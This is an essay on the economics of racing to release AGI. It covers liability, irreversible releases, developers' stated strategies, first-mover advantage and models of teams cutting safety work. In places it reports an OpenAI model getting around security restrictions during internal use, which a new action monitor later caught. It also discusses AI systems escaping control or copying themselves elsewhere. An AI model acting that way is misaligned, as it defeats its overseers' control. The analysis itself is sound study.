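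How much of the harm should a developer pay for? Write $\pi$ for the chance that the system is safe, $B$ for the developer's profit, $C$ for the gain to customers, $H$ for the total harm and $\ell$ for the developer's liability. In a single period, entry pays for the developer, and for society, when

$$\pi B>(1-\pi)\,\ell\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi(B+C)>(1-\pi)H$$

The two conditions agree if

$$\ell=\frac{B}{B+C}\,H$$

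and the same liability works in the two-period model. If customers gain 300 for every 100 of profit, a developer should pay a quarter of the harm, or $10 billion for a disaster that costs $40 billion. A developer that paid for all the harm but received only a quarter of the benefit would hold back too much.

Correct liability makes the firms' joint interest match society's, but it doesn't stop them from competing against that interest. If the harm in the numerical case is 400, a liability of 100 is exactly right, yet at a risk of 57% both firms still enter too early. Choi and colleagues therefore also want to shrink the leader's advantage and make AI systems less alike. Cutting the leader's share from 75% to 60% would make both firms wait in the first row. They suggest public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and more computing power and data for academic researchers.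 Choi and colleagues see a case for direct regulation based on risk, such as the European Union's AI Act, where governments have little influence over the leader's advantage and the similarity of AI systems.

Open-weight models only partly fit this list. They may weaken the leader's hold on the market, but the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system, which is impossible once the weights are public.

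### Releases that nobody can take back

The assumption holds for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice from the company's own servers, because the company can stop the advice by switching the chatbot off. It holds less well if the system has written faulty software that customers keep using. It fails if criminals have learned from the system how to make a pathogen, or if the system has copied itself to other people's computers. In the worst case, an AGI that has escaped its developers' control might prevent them from withdrawing it.

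The model also assumes that an unsafe system always fails in the first period, so a system that doesn't fail then must be safe. But an AGI might behave well for years and then fail in a situation nobody had tried. Waiting can also do harm, as the escape of OpenAI's models showed.

Choi and colleagues note that a release has no value as an experiment if the firm can't withdraw the system. The news comes too late for the firm that released it, though a rival can still learn from it. In the numerical case, suppose an unsafe system goes on doing the same damage in the second period, and its developer pays again. The range of risks at which the firms make a mistake then changes as follows:

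| | Test catches 90% | Test catches 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm can withdraw the system | Premature entry at 55–60% | Too little entry at 62–64% |
| Firm cannot withdraw the system | Premature entry at 36–43% | Premature entry at 39–43% |

The ranges for premature entry include those where it is only one of two equilibria. When firms can't withdraw a system, they face the liability twice, so they become more cautious and refuse risks they would otherwise have accepted. But caution also becomes more valuable, and the firms are still not cautious enough. With the weaker test, there is premature entry instead of too little entry. The model ends after two periods, so a system released later has less time to do damage, which makes waiting look somewhat better than it should.

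Even this extra caution depends on the developer paying for the continuing damage. A developer bankrupted by the first disaster would pay nothing for later harm, so it chooses as if it could withdraw the system. At a risk of 57%, both developers would again enter immediately, and the damage to everyone else would continue.

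## The developers' own reasons for releasing early, leading or staying out

OpenAI cites learning from releases as one of its main reasons for releasing early and often. In Choi and colleagues' model, a release works as an experiment only if the firm can withdraw the system afterwards.

### Releasing in steps

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from early 2025, OpenAI says it now expects the first AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AGI instead came as a sudden leap, developers could only practise for that moment, and they should treat weak systems with more caution than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI took this approach when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, for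 fear of misuse.

Early release lets users try things that no tester thought of, and lets people and governments adjust to one system before a stronger one arrives. If progress is gradual, the first failures should also be fairly small. OpenAI accepts that some future model may be too risky for general release. It might then limit the model to trusted users, or release only tools and technologies the model had developed.

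Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the statement biases the company towards release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The objection is strongest for rare, large failures. A system with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year has a 95% chance of causing none in five years, so a clean record is weak evidence that it is safe.

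*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a later example of learning from use. During limited use inside the company, a model that could work unaided for long periods got around security restrictions in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company restored limited access.

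This is good evidence that tests alone aren't enough. But OpenAI learned these lessons before it entered the market, from use it could stop at any time. The lessons support trying a system on a small scale first, and they don't show that a developer has to sell it to the public to find its faults. OpenAI also warns that lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones, and the argument for proceeding in steps depends on most of them holding.

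### Why reversible releases come sooner

A developer can take a step earlier if it can also take it back. In the $10 billion case, the lone developer could never recover its launch cost. Suppose instead that it gets part of the cost back if it withdraws the system, and can pay $10 billion to enter again later. Its thresholds become:

| Launch cost recovered on withdrawal | Enters at | Withdraws at |
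|---|---|---|
| None | $20 billion | Never |
| 50% | $18.9 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 90% | $15.2 billion | $6.2 billion |
| 99% | $12.2 billion | $8.2 billion |

Recovering half the launch cost makes little difference, because the developer still loses $5 billion if it withdraws. As the recoverable share approaches 100%, the entry threshold falls to the $10 billion launch cost, and waiting has no extra value. A rival therefore has more effect when the launch is irreversible. It lowered the threshold for an irreversible launch from $20 billion to $13.3 billion, whereas a developer with a fully reversible launch would enter at $10 billion even without a rival.

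Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, builds a model of AI releases on a similar distinction. A single firm can issue a patch, such as a price change or a small improvement to an existing model, which is cheap and easy to reverse. It can also make a pivot, such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse. The firm privately tracks a measure $z$ of its technology and reputation, which moves at random. It does nothing while $z$ stays between two triggers. At the lower trigger it patches, and at the upper one it pivots. Either action moves $z$ to a target between the triggers. Each trigger $\beta_i$ satisfies

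$$V(\beta_i)=V(z_i^*)-K_i$$

where $V$ is the value of the firm, $z_i^*$ is the target and $K_i$ is the cost of the release. The firm acts when the gain from moving to the target just covers the cost. A higher cost requires a larger gain, so the firm waits longer and then makes a bigger change. The result is a pattern of quiet spells, frequent patches and rare pivots, which Buhai also sees at the large AI companies. Buhai proposes ways to test the model on companies' release notes but doesn't carry them out.

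The difference in timing comes from the cost of a release. Buhai assumes that patches are cheaper and easier to reverse, so the model, unlike the table above, doesn't isolate the effect of reversibility. The model must also limit what a patch can achieve, since otherwise no firm would pay more for a pivot. Reversibility matters separately when the firm is in debt. Debt can delay a pivot, but the resulting loss is at most what a new owner would expect to pay to change course after a bankruptcy. Debt doesn't change the timing of patches that a new owner could make for free.

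Buhai's firm has no rival and can't cause a catastrophe, but the reasoning still suggests an order for releasing an AGI: first to staff, then to trusted users, then to paying customers through the developer's own servers, and last, if ever, as a downloadable file. The developer can still cut off access at every stage except the last.

### Research without products

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, chose to stay out of the market. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy (Hetzner, 2024). The company's website promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" (Fortune, 2025). SSI still planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

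In November 2025, Sutskever explained the plan to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that companies in the market have to take part in a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs, while a company without products can concentrate on research and "come out only when we are ready, and not before". Such a company has no customers to lose when a rival launches a better chatbot, so it lacks one of the usual reasons to hurry.

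When Patel asked whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He said the company might change course because the research could take a long time, and because people can't grasp what powerful AI is like from essays and need to see it. He now placed more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance", which he said might affect the company's plans. Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them and engineers corrected the failures.

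Sutskever replied that even the direct route would end in a gradual release, and that the question was what to release first. He imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns each job by doing it. If he is right, part of the system's development can happen only after it enters the market, and nobody can fully test beforehand what it will become.

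SSI and OpenAI therefore disagree more about where to start than about gradual release. Like the follower in Choi and colleagues' model, SSI can learn from its rivals' weaker systems without selling any of its own. But SSI would learn less about its own system if its methods were very different from theirs, and Sutskever says it is trying something different.

In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) raised the prospect of a first product from SSI. By 26 November, SSI had still released no model, product, paper or public demonstration, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026), which gave it a 40% chance of releasing nothing before the end of 2028.

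### Who pays for waiting

SSI has raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026, and employs roughly 50 people, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agreement with SSI provides access to Nvidia's newest systems and will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold.

$8 billion is a lot of money for a company with no sales, but it would last about a year and a half at the rate OpenAI was already spending on experiments in 2025, which estimates cited by Patel put at $5–6 billion a year. Sutskever answered that rivals spend much of their money and computing power on serving customers. He said they also need engineers and salespeople, put researchers to work on product features, and divide the rest among many projects. In his view, the difference in what is left for research is much smaller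 than the difference in their total resources.

Sales pay for research but also draw resources away from it. They also bring in data, because customers show a developer what its system gets wrong. A company without sales depends on investors who will wait. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer would reveal itself. Nvidia may find it easier to wait than most investors, since it also sells chips to the companies it funds.

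Income from one product can help a developer wait longer before releasing the next. In the $10 billion case, a research bill of $400 million a year lowered the entry threshold from $20 billion to $12.6 billion. If existing sales covered that bill whether or not the developer released its new system, they would remove this pressure to release early. But customers may leave if a rival offers something better, and the developer would then need the new release to keep its income. SSI has no product income to protect, but a rival's AGI could still make its research worthless before it has sold anything.

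### A careful company at the frontier

Like OpenAI, Anthropic sells its models, but it also justifies competing by pointing to the influence it gains. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that it must reach the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards, as Tan recounts in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

The case for Anthropic taking part is most persuasive if others will build AGI anyway. A careful company that dropped out would then leave the decisions to less careful ones. One that stays at the frontier can study dangers that appear only in the strongest models. If it makes money with strict safeguards, rivals can less easily claim that safeguards cost too much, and governments can base rules on a working example.

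None of this requires being the first to release AGI, because a company close behind the leader has similar models to study and much the same influence. But keeping up takes money, which comes largely from selling products in the race the company hopes to make safer.

Other developers justify their part in the race in similar ways. Tan notes that Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described American-led AGI as protection against an authoritarian alternative. Each developer believes the world is safer if its own AGI comes first.

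### When a developer thinks its own system is safer

Tan's basic model assumes that both systems are equally safe, so the loss from a catastrophe cancels. Now suppose a developer thinks its own system is safe with probability $\pi_s$ and its rival's with the lower probability $\pi_r$. If the winner takes all, its payoffs from leading and following are

$$L=\pi_s V-(1-\pi_s)D-I,\qquad F=-(1-\pi_r)D$$

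Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$L-F=\pi_s V-I+D(\pi_s-\pi_r)$$

The last term is what *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the saviour premium, the expected harm that the developer thinks it prevents by going first. Setting $L-F$ to zero gives the entry threshold

$$V=\frac{I-D(\pi_s-\pi_r)}{\pi_s}$$

With a launch cost of 1, a loss of 10 and safety probabilities of 0.9 and 0.85, the premium is 10 × (0.9 − 0.85) = 0.5. The threshold is then (1 − 0.5)/0.9 = 0.56, half the value of 1.11 when both systems are equally safe.

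A larger possible catastrophe now makes the developer enter sooner. If the loss is 20, the premium covers the whole launch cost and the threshold falls to zero. The developer would release an AGI worth nothing to it, just to keep its rival from going first. With a loss of 1,000, a safety advantage of a tenth of a percentage point has the same effect. A limited disaster would also make this developer enter sooner if it convinced the developer that the stakes were higher.

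This reasoning causes problems when both developers use it. Suppose both systems are in fact safe with probability 0.9, but each developer puts its rival's at 0.85. Each is ready to enter at 0.56. The one that enters expects to lose 1.5, when it would have lost only 1 by following, so it takes an extra loss of 0.5 to guard against a rival whose system is as safe as its own.

Releasing sooner also leaves less time for safety research. In the earlier example with an AGI worth a constant 5, the rivals release after about one year, with an 80% chance of catastrophe. If each thinks the other's system is five percentage points less safe than its own, they release after less than six months, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 90%.

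Tan connects this to the "unilateralist's curse", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues. When several people can each take a risky step alone, the one who judges it most favourably decides for everyone. If two equally safe developers are each as likely to overestimate their safety as to underestimate it, and their errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one overestimates it. A developer that overestimates its safety is also more likely to enter first.

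Still, some developers may be right that their own system is safer than a rival's. Tan accepts that companies which invest different amounts in safety research can end up with systems that differ in safety. If one system is safe with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.85, and one of them is about to enter the market, everyone is better off if the safer one enters.

That doesn't justify entering at 0.56, however. If the less safe developer knows that its rival is safer, it prefers to lead only once AGI is worth

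$$\frac{1+10\times0.05}{0.85}=1.76$$

Until then, the safer developer faces no threat and can keep working. The effect of a safety difference therefore depends on whether the two developers agree about it:

| What the developers believe | First entry |
|---|---|
| Both systems are equally safe (0.9) | 1.11 |
| Each thinks its own is safer (0.9 and 0.85) | 0.56 |
| Both agree which one is safer (0.9 and 0.85) | 1.76 |

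The safer developer breaks even only at 2.22, so it still expects a loss when it enters at 1.76. But it enters later than two equal developers would, and the safer system comes out first. Safety tests that both developers trusted could therefore give them a reason to wait rather than hurry.

A developer that succeeds in influencing others also has less reason to rush. In the example, if Anthropic's influence raised its rival's safety probability from 0.85 to 0.89, the saviour premium would shrink from 0.5 to 0.1, and Anthropic's threshold would rise from 0.56 to 1.

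### Keeping the strongest models in-house

A developer can also keep its strongest model for its own staff while it sells weaker ones. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that employees of both companies were debating whether to do this with future frontier models.

A developer can extend its lead without entering the market by using its model internally. Suppose it is six months ahead of its rival and builds a model that doubles the speed of research. If it keeps the model to itself, then in the six months before the rival has a similar model, it makes as much progress as it would previously have made in a year, and its lead in technology doubles. If it sells the model and the rival's researchers use it too, both speed up and the lead stays the same. Keeping the model private also stops competitors from studying its answers and criminals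 from using it.

Internal use also reduces how much a developer loses by waiting. In the $10 billion case, suppose a lone developer can get half of the system's yearly value from internal use. Entering the market then adds only the other half, so the developer waits until the whole system is worth $40 billion instead of $20 billion.

For OpenAI and Sutskever, an obvious drawback of withholding the strongest systems is that the public can't see them or prepare for them, and the eventual release is a larger step. Rivals can't see them either, so they may overestimate the developer's lead and race harder.

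According to Axios, Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI's experience supports this, because its long-running model got around restrictions before the company had sold it to anyone. Someone could also steal a model that its developer never meant to release. And if internal use speeds up research, more dangerous models arrive sooner, leaving less time to make them safe.

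A developer can have more reason to release AGI if using it internally is already dangerous. In Tan's example, a developer that stayed out of the market faced no risk as long as its rival stayed out too, and it broke even on entry when AGI was worth 2.22. If internal use already carries a 5% chance of the same catastrophe, half the risk of a release, entry adds only another 5 percentage points. A developer that won't switch the model off then breaks even on release when AGI is worth 1.67.

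## How much the first to enter gains

Tan's developers race below the break-even threshold because the follower's share of the prize, $S$, is zero. The table shows how Tan's thresholds change as $S$ increases. As before, a launch costs 1, the safety probability is 0.9 and each developer loses 10 in a catastrophe.

| Follower's share | First entry | Break-even | Planner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
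| 0 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 3.33 |
| 0.2 | 1.85 | 2.78 | 3.33 |
| One third | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

When the follower gets one third, all three thresholds meet and nobody enters at an expected loss. They meet because the first developer enters when leading and following are worth the same. If leading is worth zero at that point, so is following, and so is their total, which is the planner's condition. With a worse catastrophe, the thresholds meet at a larger follower's share. If each developer would lose 100, that share is 48%.

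How much better it is to finish first than second also determines which game RAND's two countries play. When finishing first was worth 100 and finishing second 20, a danger of 10 left them in a prisoner's dilemma. If finishing second were worth 60, a country that accelerated alone would gain only 0.2 × (100 − 60) = 8, which is less than the danger of 10, so mutual restraint would be an equilibrium.

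The timing of the first entry also depends on what the follower must pay for its share. Tan's follower pays nothing. Suppose instead that, once it has seen that the leader's system is safe, the follower can win a third of the market by building a competing one. If that costs as much as the leader's launch, the follower stays out until AGI is worth 3. Below that value the leader has the whole market, so the first entry falls back to when AGI is worth 1.11. If the follower can copy the leader's work for 0.3, the first entry doesn't come until AGI is worth 2.43, so cheap copying delays entry.

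### Why customers might stay with the leader

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) compares AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years, until one or a few dominated and could charge monopoly prices. Network effects were part of the reason, since people join a social network because others are on it. A ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up, so Korinek and Vipra expect network effects to matter much less for AI.

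Economies of scale matter at least as much as entering first. Training a leading model costs the same however many people use it. If training costs $10 billion and the market yields $50 billion after running costs, five developers can cover their training costs. If training costs rise to $100 billion and the market grows to $250 billion, only two can. This favours large developers, which may not be the first to enter.

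User data gives an early entrant a more direct advantage. Learning from customers improves the developer's model, and a better model attracts more customers. Choi and colleagues stress rare requests, which are hard to foresee before release. But Korinek and Vipra don't consider user data the main source of better models, and its value may fall quickly as it accumulates. If the leader has 100 million conversations and the follower has 10 million, another 10 million would double the follower's data but add only 10% to the leader's. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans compares user data to a study group that helps a student with poor textbooks catch up with a richer student.

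The first to enter also benefits when switching takes effort. People can switch chatbots in a minute, though many don't bother. It's harder to replace an agent that has learned a person's habits or works inside a company's other software, because the customer has to teach the new one and rebuild the connections. An AGI that did whole jobs would be more like the agent, so the first AGI may keep its customers more easily than chatbots do.

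### What the user numbers show

Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers that had models better than the original GPT-4 by November 2024. A year earlier, GPT-4 had been well ahead of every other model. On a leaderboard where people judged competing answers, OpenAI's best model was expected to beat Google's only 55% of the time, and xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its rivals, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its being first.

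Two years later, OpenAI was still ahead, but Google had come much closer. CTV News reported that OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and that competition had kept it from reaching one billion users by its planned date. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September. Google counts monthly users instead. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* reported over 750 million for the Gemini app, and the Turkish technology site Webrazzi's *Google Gemini, 1 milyar aylık aktif kullanıcıya ulaştı* (2026) reported 1 billion on 12 August.

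Weekly and monthly counts aren't comparable, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once in four weeks. Growth rates are a little easier to compare, and each company's count rose by about a third over roughly the same part of 2026. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) provides a monthly figure to compare with Google's. It reported the estimate, by the research firm Sensor Tower, in June, two months before Gemini reached 1 billion. Since OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users means at least as many monthly ones, it probably kept its lead through September.

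Measures of ChatGPT's lead differ considerably. When ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported that people spent four times as long in it as in the next-largest AI app. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini.

Between the two largest apps, the follower has about 20% of the time spent and up to 45% of the users. Tan's formula puts the first entry at 1.85 for the lower share and 11.1 for the higher one. However, $S$ is a share of profit, not of time spent or users. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, and a large share of a market without profits isn't worth much. Google is also an unusually strong follower, since it could offer Gemini to the billions of people who already used its other products.

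### Copies, free models and second suppliers

Rivals learn from the leader's product. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an essay on the legal site Lawfare, gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked, and competitors redirected their research towards it. Four months after o1's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach.

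Competitors can also train their models on answers from the leader's model, a technique called distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese developers had run more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Both kinds of copying become much easier once the leader enters the market, though spies and departing employees can also take ideas from a developer that keeps its model in-house.

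Open-weight models limit what the leader can charge. At the end of 2026, the best of them are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, cost a tenth as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Opus 5.5 (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026).

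For many customers, that is good enough. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. The chairmen also warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). If so, switching costs are considerable, but in this case they protect developers that entered later.

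Many customers can use more than one supplier. A company can send each task to whichever model does it best or most cheaply that month. Flat subscription fees discourage people from paying for several chatbots, but Korinek and Vipra point out that a service offering several models for one fee avoids this problem.

A developer that had the only AGI for four months, the time between o1 and R1, would gain very little from that alone. If the market yields the same profit every year and interest is 4%, the first four months account for 1.3% of its present value. A leader that then split the market equally would end up with 50.7% of the total. To gain much more, it would have to use those months to tie customers to its product or to pull ahead in research. But even a small edge can lead developers to release sooner. In Qi's model, a split of 51 to 49 brought the first release forward by a year.

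### A lead in research

Korinek and Vipra describe an advantage that earlier digital platforms didn't have. A developer whose staff work with better AI builds its next model faster, and that model then speeds up later research. Unless progress gets too hard too quickly, the leader may get far enough ahead to dominate the market.

But the loop depends on internal use, and a developer that sells its model shares the benefit with its rivals. If the lasting advantage comes from the loop, developers have a strong reason to do research quickly but only a weak reason to enter the market quickly. User data and loyal customers give them a reason to enter early, because they can get those only by selling something.

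Whether the leader pulls away depends partly on whether we measure its lead in time or in capability. If the follower is six months behind and goes through the same stages at the same pace, it stays six months behind, however fast AI makes the research. But the gap in capability can change. On each path in the next table, a developer starts at a capability of 1 and takes a year to reach 2. The paths differ in how progress continues after that.

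| How progress continues | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's after 12 months | After 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| By the same amount each year | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Doubling every year | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Each doubling takes half as long as the last | 1.50 | 3.00 |

On the third path, the leader is seven times as capable after 23 months. Progress can't continue like this for long, because capability would become infinite after two years. Shortages of chips and electricity, or the time that experiments take, would slow progress before then. But even a few months on this path might matter.

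The lead in time grows only if the leader can do something the follower can't do at the same stage, such as running more chips or sabotaging its rival. It shrinks if the follower skips steps by copying.

### Could the first state with AGI dominate the others?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan argues that the first state to achieve AGI would gain decisive military, political and economic dominance over the second. In the strongest version of the argument, a state with AGI can run as many copies as its chips allow, so a shortage of skilled people no longer holds it back. It uses most of the copies to improve AI, and its capability follows the third path in the table. Within months it is several times as capable as its rival, and it uses its systems for weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks. It doesn't need to stay ahead forever if it can use its lead once to stop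 the rival from ever building an AGI.

Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race, but they agree that a state could win one lastingly only by permanently disabling its competitor. It would have to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it afterward, or threaten it with annihilation. Otherwise, they see no point at which a race would end. The space race ended when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, whereas military AI capabilities keep accumulating. New weapons have historically spread to other countries able to build them.

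They also doubt that AI could disarm a nuclear power. Many of China's nuclear systems aren't networked, so a cyberattack would have trouble reaching them. And a state that believed its rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it might attack first, with the weapons it already had. This is a serious obstacle to the argument for dominance, because a lead of several months has little military use if the leader doesn't dare exploit it.

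Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader's technology spreads to its rivals. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In an all-out race, spies would try to steal models from private data centres, which Arbel and Tokson consider easier targets than government facilities holding nuclear secrets. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) adds that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those figures are too old to describe the models of late 2026, and they don't show how long the remaining 2% would take to close.

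Some military and industrial leads have lasted for decades, such as those Arbel and Tokson cite in stealth aircraft and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Copying these takes factories, enormous investment and unwritten practical knowledge. They argue that AI research spreads more easily, through papers, public access to models and researchers who change employers.

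They accept that self-improving AI could create a lasting lead, but only if the returns are exponential, and they expect diminishing returns instead. In the table, exponential growth preserves the leader's advantage, and the lead grows only if growth is faster than exponential. But that forecast of diminishing returns was published in May 2026, and AI progress has sped up since then.

Chips don't spread to competitors as easily as ideas do. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest data centers, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

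This is a fourteenfold gap between two sites, and the gap between the countries could be larger or smaller, depending on how many other sites each has. The hardware gap also doesn't measure how far apart the models are. Chinese developers trail by months despite having much less hardware, so better algorithms, copying or both must have made up for much of the difference. The comparison doesn't apply to a race between two American companies that can buy the same chips.

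The gap in chips could matter more once AI does the research, because a country with fourteen times as many chips could run fourteen times as many AI researchers. America's lead would then depend on industrial capacity, as the leads in stealth aircraft and chip-printing machines do. Arbel and Tokson's own exceptions therefore suggest that a lead in AGI might last longer than a lead in chatbots.

Governments act on the reward they expect, even if they are wrong about it. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and made global dominance its main goal. Suppose two developers believe that the follower will get nothing, when it would get a third. They enter at 1.11, as in the first row of the first table. At that value, the leader can expect to lose 1.33 and the follower 0.67, so the leader would have been better off as the follower.

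### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The most useful measurement would be how long the closest rival takes to match each new capability on the same test. The four months between o1 and R1 are one data point, but release dates can mislead because the leader may have used its system internally for months beforehand. Outside evaluators would need to test models when developers finish training them. They should also record how much more the leader's system can do at each date, because that gap can widen even if the lag in months stays constant. Tan's assumption that the winner takes all will look wrong if both the lag and the gap stay small while AI takes over the research, and more believable if they grow.

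A developer could test the research loop by giving one team its newest internal model and a similar team the best model its rivals have. If the first team finished the same projects 10% faster, the developer would gain about five weeks on its rivals each year, before accounting for any copying.

Measuring the advantage in the market would require knowing how much spending customers move to a rival when it releases a better or cheaper model, and how much profit each developer makes afterwards. Business customers that rely on agents would be the most informative group, since their situation is most like that of a future AGI customer.

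No experiment can safely test whether a state could turn a few months' lead into control over a nuclear-armed rival. Measuring how long leads last would at least show how much time the state would have to try.

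## Whether more rivals, closer rivals and better-informed rivals raise the danger

A lead also affects how developers behave while it lasts. Most of the models so far have two identical developers, so they can't show whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one, or how adding more competitors changes the danger. The models that address these questions mostly leave out release dates. Instead, their developers choose how much safety work to give up for speed. This is nearly the same choice, because a team that skips safety work can release sooner.

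### Skimping on safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built one of the first models of this kind. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$. Each team then chooses its safety level $\pi$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, $c-\pi$, builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability $\pi$, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

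A weaker team can therefore win by taking more risk. If the strongest team has a capability of 1.5 and takes every precaution, its score is 0.5, and a team with a capability of 1.2 can beat it by cutting its own safety below 0.7. When $\mu$ is large, this rarely works, because dropping all precautions adds only one point to a score that depends mostly on capability.

A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster and $1-e$ if a rival builds a safe AI, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. If $e$ is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

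Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. Suppose at first that neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each has an even chance of winning. If both take full precautions, a team that cut its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it would also add a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where it was going to win anyway, which fully offsets the gain. Neither team benefits from cutting safety, so there is no disaster.

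Now let each team learn its own capability but not its rival's. In equilibrium, a team chooses

$$\pi=\frac{c}{e(n-1)+1}$$

up to a maximum of 1. In this case that is half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 sets its safety at only 0.2, because it knows it will probably lose, and its own recklessness can hurt it only if it wins. The stronger team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3 and its safety 2/3, so the chance of a disaster is 33%.

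If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, $\Delta$:

$$\pi=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

again up to 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead sets its safety at 0.3. To beat it, the other team would have to be 0.3 less safe, which means taking no precautions and causing a certain disaster. If the leader were any safer, the other team could overtake it and still have some chance of success. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of a disaster is 42%.

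### Why knowing more can be worse

The teams in the model judge their positions correctly, so none of this comes from mistakes. A team that doesn't know it is weak behaves like an average team, which has a good chance of winning and so has reason to be careful. Once it learns that it is weak, it has little to lose by taking risks. Public information also makes strong teams reckless. A team near the top of the range feels secure if it knows only its own capability, but not if it can see a rival close behind.

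As capability becomes more important, the danger falls faster when capabilities are private than when they are public. A reckless team wins under private information only if every team is weak, whereas under public information it wins if the top two teams are close, which happens much more often. In the worked case, if capabilities range up to 10, the chance of a disaster is 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information.

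The order can change when there is less enmity. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only up to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% with private information, 67% with public information and 50% with no information.

Armstrong and colleagues argued that the case of complete ignorance was realistic at the time. Teams in 2013 knew what money and staff they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. AI companies in 2026 constantly test their models on shared benchmarks and study each other's releases, so they are much closer to the case of public information.

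Adding teams usually makes the model's race more dangerous. The table keeps enmity at 1.

| What teams know | Capability up to 2: two teams | Five teams | Capability up to 10: two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Five teams are usually more dangerous than two. The top two are more likely to be close together, and a team that knows nothing about capabilities has less to lose by taking a risk because it probably would not have won anyway. The exception is when teams have private information and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries.

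### Teams that drop out

Armstrong and colleagues fix the number of teams in advance. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, ask instead which teams would pay to take part. A team that invests $x_i$ while its rival invests $x_j$ builds the dominant AGI with probability

$$p_i=a_i\,\frac{x_i}{b_i+x_i+x_j}$$

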